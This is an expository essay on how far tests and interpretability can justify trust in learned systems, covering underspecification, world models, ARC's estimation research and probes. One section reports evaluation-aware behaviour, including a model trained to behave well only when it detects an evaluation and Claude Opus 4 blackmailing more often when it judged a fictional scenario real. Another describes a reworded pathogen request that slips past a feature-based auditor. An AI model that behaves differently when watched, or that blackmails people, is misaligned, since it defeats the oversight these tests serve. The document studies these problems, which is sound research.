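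One proposed solution is for AI systems to learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn a detailed predictive model of their surroundings and build a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The proposal relies on earlier results that let researchers measure how far such a simplified model departs from the detailed one. It is still a research plan rather than a working method for general-purpose AI.

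A learned world model is also a learned heuristic, so someone has to check how well it matches the world in untested cases. In a review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or evaluations can also lead to unsafe decisions. A car maker might prove that its controller never hits anyone in a learned model of traffic. If the model's training data included no child running out from behind a parked van, the proof may not cover that case.

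## Different internal procedures behind the same test results

A simple program might call every year that is divisible by 4 a leap year. A second program might use the full rule, which excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be. The two programs agree on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, so no test within that range can distinguish them. Anyone who reads the code can see that they will differ in 2100. If the answers came from a large neural network instead, a tester wouldn't know whether it followed one of these rules or another that also fits those years.

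Not knowing a learned heuristic's internal procedure doesn't weaken the statistical bounds for inputs like the tested ones, but it matters for other kinds of inputs, because procedures with the same test results can give different answers on them.

### Fifty networks with the same score

A training method is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out samples but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how large these differences can be. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, all from the same pretrained model. They tested the networks on distorted pictures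 and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
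| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on standard pictures. Their scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures, where the best and worst copies are probably about ten percentage points apart. A copy's score on standard pictures barely predicts its score on distorted ones. However, these differences are small compared with the average fall in accuracy from 76% to 20%, so most of the fall came from a weakness that all 50 copies shared.

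As in the verifier's comparisons of networks, a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, even when the right answer is unknown. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of standard pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, so their average error rate on ObjectNet had to be at least 25%. The actual rate was 74%, well above this minimum, because both copies were often wrong about the same picture, whether they gave the same answer or different ones.

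Underspecification also affects models that anyone can read. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from genes and basic personal data. People often inherit certain gene variants together, so a formula can use any one of them and predict almost equally well. The 1,000 formulas were about equally accurate for British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied far more in accuracy for people the study classed as non-British. A reader can see which variant a formula uses, but the training data may not show which variant affects eye pressure.

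### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied a task where the right answer is known for every case. They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to continue the lists. The models never saw a map, but one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

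Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At some turns, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable. The table shows how often the whole route was valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

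The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour, which is close to the 69% that were valid. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

A common test, which checks whether the model's next move is legal, gave almost no warning. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the discs already played, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

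Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model 0.50. The map they drew from the random-walk model's routes contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

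Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the models' internal activity and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current location from this activity at least 90% of the time. At intersections they had not used to fit the method, they could also predict where a legal move would lead in 89% of cases. They describe this as a highly faithful map, although it still misses a fair number of streets.

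The random-walk model fails mainly because it stops correctly tracking its position on this map. The risk is greatest when at least 60 moves have been made and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the internal signal for the correct position, success on a detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

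A failure, like a success, can have several explanations. Both models take illegal turns after detours, but the random-walk model might need only more practice with long rides, while the shortest-route model does not seem to have learned most of the map. It reached the 90% mark for only 13% of intersections, and none of its rides succeeded on the same detour test.

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in physics. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted positions well, but after further training to predict forces, it did not reproduce Newton's law of gravity. The taxi results are a reason for some caution in interpreting this failure too, because a model can contain accurate information and still fail to use it on a new task.

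### Arithmetic from many small rules

A language model that gives the right answer to 226 − 68 might subtract column by column, or it might have memorised the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024 and found that they mostly combined many narrow rules instead, a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

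A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three. The real rules overlap much more, and each raises the score of the right answer only slightly.

To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues tried to classify the most important neurons in Llama3-8B by the type of rule they seemed to follow, and succeeded for 91% of them. They then switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy, which had been 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the rule and by less on other problems.

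If a model used column subtraction, every test would exercise the same few steps, so correct answers on a varied set of problems would be good evidence that it could solve the rest. With a collection of narrow rules, 226 − 68 and 517 − 389 may depend on quite different neurons, so correct answers give little evidence about which other problems the model will get wrong.

Full access to the neurons did not make this clear either. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, though they had expected fewer. The rules gave the right answer only somewhat less support on the problems it got wrong.

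In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account of addition, based partly on two of the same models. They proposed that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations, which is much closer to a single general method. Both accounts could be partly right. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for types of rule that people can recognise, so they may have missed others.

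### The argument for exact learning

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that good average results are the wrong goal for tasks with definite rules, such as arithmetic or working out an insurance payout. It proposes exact learning instead, which requires a system to be right on every valid input. The developer of a general-purpose system can't know what people will ask it, so the system has to do well on every possible distribution of inputs. This means doing well on every input, because a distribution could contain only the input the system handles worst.

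They cite experiments in which transformers got every new example from the training distribution right but did no better than chance on examples from a different distribution, even though the networks could represent the right rule. They also prove that a standard learning method can need an enormous number of examples to find the exact rule, even in a simple class of yes-or-no rules, unless someone tailors the method and the data to the task.

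These results show that a system can do well on average and still be wrong in some cases, like the leap-year rule that checks only for divisibility by 4. Exact learning is a goal, but it does not give testers a way to tell when a system has reached it. Confirming that still requires a proof or a known structure, such as c12's table of 131 scores.

Someone also has to decide which inputs count as valid. No finite computer can multiply numbers of every length, so valid inputs must have a maximum length, which users may later exceed. György and colleagues accept that correctness on all new data is impossible for image and speech recognition, where no rules define the right answer.

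The claim that exact learning is essential for general intelligence is too strong. Mathematicians make mistakes but still produce reliable results, partly because they check each other's work. Similarly, a model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if the proof checker Lean rejects its invalid proofs. The proofs this system returns are valid, but the system is not exact because it sometimes gives no answer. The claim is more convincing for tasks without a reliable checker, such as applying an insurance policy to an unusual combination of circumstances.

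### Understanding c14 by experiment

Reading a program's code is not always enough to understand it. Herrmann and Pallez could read the few lines of c14, FunSearch's packing rule for item sizes that follow a particular Weibull distribution, but could not tell from them how the rule would pack items.

For an item of size s and a bin with remaining space b and capacity c, the program starts with the score

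(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

The program then makes the score negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. If it stopped there, it would use an exact fit if there was one and otherwise nearly always open a new bin. But it then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, a step with no obvious purpose.

Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which puts an item in the emptiest open bin that has room. When neither rule opened a new bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not, typically when Worst Fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free. Roughly, c14 looks for an exact fit, then for the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and otherwise opens a new bin. The code contains no threshold of 20, and c14 departs from this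 description fairly often.

The code for c14 shows slightly more than they suggested when they concluded that understanding it was no different from studying a black box. A reader can see from the last step that reordering the bins in the list may change where an item goes, which a black-box tester might never think to try.

c14 therefore seems to use the same idea as c12, which is to accept a very tight fit but otherwise avoid leaving gaps that are too small to use. This explains why such rules need many items, so that larger gaps have time to fill up, and few small ones, which could have used the smaller gaps. On short loads, c14 does even worse relative to Best Fit than c12 does.

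Herrmann and Pallez's adjustable rules apply this idea with two thresholds, a and b. The item goes into the tightest-fitting bin if the leftover space would be at most a. Otherwise, an ordinary rule such as First Fit or Worst Fit chooses among the bins where the leftover space would be at least about b. On c12's distribution, the rule with a = 5, b = 24 and First Fit used 0.71% fewer bins than c12. On c14's distribution, the rule with a = 1, b = 21 and Worst Fit used 0.12% fewer bins than c14. These gains are small, and the main advantage is that people can understand the rule and adapt it to new item sizes.

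The two conditions do not predict every failure. The load of 100 items of size 70 meets both, but c12 packs it badly because it leaves each gap of 80 open for an item that fits better than a 70, and none arrives. The sizes therefore also have to vary enough that better-fitting items arrive later. On another Weibull distribution with almost no items below 20, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on Herrmann and Pallez's chart.

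### Systems that can recognise a test

Test results support a claim about actual use only if the system behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only then. According to US regulators, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have produced more passing results.

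Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies the same problem in AI systems. He calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any clue related to whether it is being tested, even if it has no intention to deceive. In one of his examples, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent relies on the guardrails to find its way, and another takes a dangerous shortcut when guardrails are few. Either could pass every test and still fail on up to half of the layouts in use.

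Santos-Grueiro's main theorem, like Srivastava's argument, concerns two systems that behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere. Neither shows that such systems are common. To show that they can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only indirectly.

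He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change, and a simpler version is easy to prove. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share t of test cases and a larger share u of cases in use. An observer sees one case, equally likely to come from either setting, and guesses "use" if the system misbehaves and "test" otherwise. The guess is right with probability

½(1 − t) + ½u = ½ + (u − t)/2

The system's behaviour can depend on the setting only through the clues it receives. If G is the highest success rate that anyone could achieve by guessing from those clues, then

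u − t ≤ 2G − 1

For example, if the best possible guess is right 60% of the time (G = 60%), the system can misbehave at most 20 percentage points more often in use than in testing. But a tester can't easily establish G. If a model guesses correctly 60% of the time, that shows only that G is at least 60%.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. This score is the probability that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.83 implies a G of at least 71%, which allows behaviour to differ between tests and real use by 42 percentage points or more. The score does not show that any model changed its behaviour that much.

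Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it could do so without writing it down.

In another Anthropic experiment that year, Claude Opus 4 had an opportunity to blackmail someone in a fictional company. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it had written that the situation was a test. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. Every run was a test, so 55.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use.

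One way to avoid this problem is to sample from actual use after the system has done the work. The law firm's lawyers did this when they chose 300 summaries at random from those the model had already written. The model could not have treated these 300 differently, because nobody had selected them when it wrote them. The bound therefore holds for the full set the lawyers drew from, whatever clues the model can recognise. But the firm can get this evidence only after it has started using the model, which is too late if a single failure could be disastrous.

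### The philosophical dispute over opacity

Philosophers disagree about whether people need to understand a system before they can trust its results. Paul Humphreys developed the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes this knowledge impossible, for example because the process has too many steps for a human to follow. On this definition, c14 was more opaque to Herrmann and Pallez before their experiments than after them. Calling a process opaque means only that one kind of support for its result is missing, and no conclusion about untested cases follows from that.

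In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can have good reason to trust an opaque process if it produces correct results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the program and its results, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Such evidence would justify trusting a new result from the same process, but someone must decide what counts as the same process. For c12, the description of the process would have to include the kind of load. For a simulation, known equations can help to limit what counts as the same process, but a learned model often has no such equations.

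Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that transparency has three forms, and that people need different forms for different purposes. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run. Herrmann and Pallez could read c14's code from the start, but they needed experiments to get even a rough idea of the algorithm. Knowledge of the algorithm is the most useful for untested loads, because people can use it to work out what the program should do. Knowledge of a particular run can reveal mistakes outside the algorithm, such as a program passing two sensor readings in the wrong order.

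In 2019, Alex London defended using accurate but unexplained systems in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, while some treatments with plausible explanations turned out to be harmful. He argued that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation, and that each system should be used only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Such tests justify relying on the system for new patients like those tested, but not for other patients or tasks. The comparison with drugs also has limits, because human bodies change slowly, while a hospital can replace all its scanners in a week.

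A 2015 example from Rich Caruana and colleagues supports the case for transparency. Researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors gave them intensive care. A new random sample from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. But if a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see.

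London's limit would also have prevented this mistake. The tests had shown that the models could predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, and deciding who should receive that care is a different task. But applying the limit required someone to notice the difference, and the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule about asthma.

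## Using a system's internals as evidence

A neural network has no rules that people can simply read, unlike the pneumonia model. But someone with white-box access, meaning access to its weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, can still learn things that aren't in any test record. In a few small cases, people have understood a network well enough to prove how often it is right without running it on every input.

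### Shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can run a network on all of them. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists.

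Transformers use a step called attention to weight each item in the input. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers to the output roughly in proportion to their weights. In the list 5, 12, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times the weight of the 38, and the other two get practically none, so the answer is 40.

This structure makes a shorter proof possible. Apart from small effects of the order of the numbers, a wrong answer beats the right one only if a certain sum is positive, and each number in the list adds one term to that sum. The last number also affects the other terms, so it stays fixed. In the list 5, 12, 40, 38, replacing the 12 with a second 5 gives one new sum, and replacing the 5 with a second 12 gives another. The original sum is the average of these two, so it is negative if both of them are. The network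 is therefore right on 5, 12, 40, 38 if it is right on 5, 5, 40, 38 and on 12, 12, 40, 38. A computer only has to check lists with at most three different numbers and allow for the worst order of each list.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
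| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder sum of worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because they rely on worst-case assumptions about every part of the calculation they skip. The cruder sum in the last row takes the worst values of two quantities separately, even though both depend on the same number, so like interval bounds it allows for combinations that can't occur. Better understanding also helps when the proof stays the same length. Proved accuracy was usually higher in networks where attention depended almost purely on size, but even in the clearest case this accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

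If a test on 299 random lists finds no mistakes, average accuracy is at least 99% with 95% confidence, a higher bound than the proof gives. But the proof has no sampling error, and it establishes the answer for every list it covers, including untested ones.

Later work has extended the method to a few other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects. In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity at many layers with a single list of features. On a small language model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds are informative for single layers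 of one type but not for the whole model.

Errors that grow from layer to layer are the main obstacle. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by a factor of up to K, the proof has to use

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound on the error after 20 layers is about 10,500. The real error may be tiny because most errors cancel, but the proof has to show that they do. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. When they approximated several of its weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

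### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer.

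ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating two events as unrelated until someone points out a connection:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Of the whole numbers up to a million, 78,498 are prime, or 7.85%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold for 0.616% of these numbers (0.0785²), or about 6,160 pairs. The true count is 8,169.

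For consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, the same multiplication also gives about 6,160 pairs of primes. The true count is one, the pair 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So the estimate is about 25% too low in the earlier case and over 6,000 times too high in this one, and nothing in the multiplication shows the difference. On the same presumption, there would be infinitely many consecutive pairs of primes with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that such probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that someone has overlooked. A judge therefore can't use such a probability as the probability of error in a decision about c12 or any other system without adding an allowance for overlooked connections.

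A correct argument can make an estimate worse. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This raises the estimated number of twin primes to about 12,320, further from the truth than before. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,240, and allowing for the remaining primes lowers it to about 8,140. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a general method for combining such arguments should have, but know of no method that has them all.

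The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an AI system whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone has established from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester can estimate the three probabilities from a few million samples, whereas seeing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸. But if a phrase that appears in one input in a million makes all three conditions true, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

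### Surprise accounting

A method that accepts arguments short of proof also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes scoring each explanation by adding up two kinds of coincidence, both measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. The first is how many details in the explanation just happened to work out, and the second is how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known.

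ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise. The last gate outputs "true" if either half of the circuit does, so on random inputs to that gate the chance of "true" is 3/4 instead of 1/2. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have required both halves to be true, and it leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106, bits of surprise. The bottom half of the circuit also always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is true for every input.

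| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate needs only one true half | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The halves also differ in a regular pattern of "not" gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact opposite of the top | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but an explanation need not be one. If a network had memorised a list of unrelated facts, a table of those facts might be the best explanation. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

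For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC also produced a heuristic estimate, which approximates the small errors instead of assuming the worst case. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the shorter proofs, but unlike a proved bound, it can be too high.

### Estimates from the weights of untrained networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) reports a case in which calculating from a network's weights beats running the network. The task is to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

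For a single ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is close to normal, so similar formulas apply. But the sums aren't exactly normal, and they are correlated because they share inputs. The method therefore carries a description of each layer's activity forward through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More detailed versions add the correlations between pairs of units, then patterns involving three or four units. The extra detail takes more computation but usually improves the estimate.

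Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each, on networks with 256 units per layer. The best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for any fixed depth and certain activation functions, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the software.

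The advantage is greatest for rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples. Running that many samples would give about a 1% chance of seeing such an event at all.

But these networks are untrained and their weights are independent random numbers, so the results are not yet evidence about any learned heuristic in use. Training creates specific connections between units, and the method leaves out many that could matter. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents small trained networks as test cases. For one with only 432 parameters, ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling with an estimate of this kind. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in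 prizes for better methods, again for random networks.

ARC's goal is still unusual, because it wants estimates that don't generalise from test results at all. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a first calculation from its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs 100 of its 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator should give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.01%, because it has been given no structural reason to treat the other inputs like the tested ones. This avoids Hume's problem, but the estimate here would probably be too low by a factor of about 10,000 until someone supplied such a reason.

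The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that there is always such an explanation that is no longer than roughly the size of the network, and that an estimator given it can match sampling. The explanation might be as incomprehensible to people as the network, in which case only a computer could use it. With a related conjecture, ARC aims to measure the limits of interpretability. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain random networks as a test case for that conjecture. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes a plan in which developers would keep training a system until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably small. This training would also reward changes that lowered the estimate without lowering the risk, so the estimator would have to withstand deliberate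 attempts to mislead it.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

Trained networks are harder to analyze, but some progress is possible if the tester also runs samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens to small transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token first. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, and these ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

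Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the test and then reweights the results, as in the estimate for the second hospital's emergency scans. Suppose a model produces a certain token only when its input ends in "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. If the tester makes half the inputs end in "zebra", each of those inputs gets a weight of two in a million, and the weighted average is one in a million, which matches the true rate. Wu and Hilton found input tokens that make the target output more likely by using gradients, which measure how the model's scores respond to small changes in the input.

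Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the event, so it would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for the altered version of c12 that fails after eight particular item sizes. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such inputs. The best one records the model's activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

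Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. However, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each event was a single output token. A law firm's model leaving out a clause after reading 40 pages would be a very different kind of event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work on trained transformers, using samples that adapt to the model's internal activity, but it too covers only single tokens on random inputs.

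### When several explanations fit one network

An explanation can match a network's behaviour without being the only one that does. Suppose a network decides whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It adds up two parts,

first part = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

second part = a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

and answers yes if the total is more than one half. For all four combinations of switches, each part alone gives 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. One researcher could therefore explain the network by the first part, which measures the difference between the switches, and another by the second, which counts them. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first part gives 0 and the second gives 1. The network answers yes, as the second explanation predicts and the first does not.

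In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues systematically searched for explanations of small networks. They found that several parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. The two accounts of how language models add numbers, one based on many narrow rules and the other on rotations, may be an example of this in larger networks.

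Compact proofs offer a partial answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade any explanation, because a better one should give a higher bound or a shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* uses them to compare rival explanations of the same networks, and argues that the earlier ones do not fully explain the behaviour. If two explanations both lead to valid proofs, both guarantees hold, so someone who only needs a guarantee doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters when people use an unproved explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

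### Explanations of untested inputs

Researchers usually find an explanation by studying a network on a set of examples, so the explanation itself may not hold on untested cases. For large language models, they often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model, then read its features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In one example, a small change of wording changed the main features of a request from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the reworded request through.

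Ladner and Althoff tried this on five families of language models, using rewordings chosen to change the features as much as possible. With one type of readable network for GPT-2, roughly 11 of the 20 most active features survived when a single word was replaced with a synonym, and about 5 survived a full rewording. With another type, about 18 and 14 survived. Some of these changes may come from the language model itself, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-word replacements.

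A verifier can check an explanation over a whole region of inputs, just as it can check a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network throughout such a region. For the two switches, checking every input between 0 and 1 would reject the explanation based on the first part. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2 and a readable network, and retraining the readable network reduced this bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording. They also had to check each layer separately, because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

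The proof about the largest of four numbers avoids this objection. Gross and colleagues got the idea for it by studying one network, but the proof itself uses the weights and covers every possible list. A wrong idea would have led to a weak bound or no proof, not to a false guarantee.

### Checking the probes

Srivastava proposes using probes to estimate failures. A probe is usually a learned heuristic too, so researchers first have to measure its accuracy on inputs where they know the right answer.

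The measurement is hardest when the condition is rare. Suppose a probe is right 99% of the time, whether or not the condition is present, and the condition occurs in one input in 10,000. Among a million inputs, the probe flags 99 of the 100 that have the condition and 9,999 of those that don't, so about 99% of its alarms are false. A tester who knew the false-alarm rate exactly could subtract the expected false alarms and still estimate how common the condition is. But if the rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, there would be about 100 extra false alarms, as many as there are real cases. To measure the rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the tester would need about 3.8 million inputs known not to have the condition.

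A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by changing the internal signal and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model's record of its position. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to check a probe for a common condition, such as whether a scan comes from an emergency patient, but researchers can't train a probe for a condition they haven't thought of.

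## Combining the evidence when failures must be very rare

The US aviation regulator wants a catastrophic failure of an airliner system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The once-in-a-billion limit excludes software faults. The industry's software standard at the time set no numerical limit for them because no available method gave a trustworthy number.

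### Why testing alone runs out

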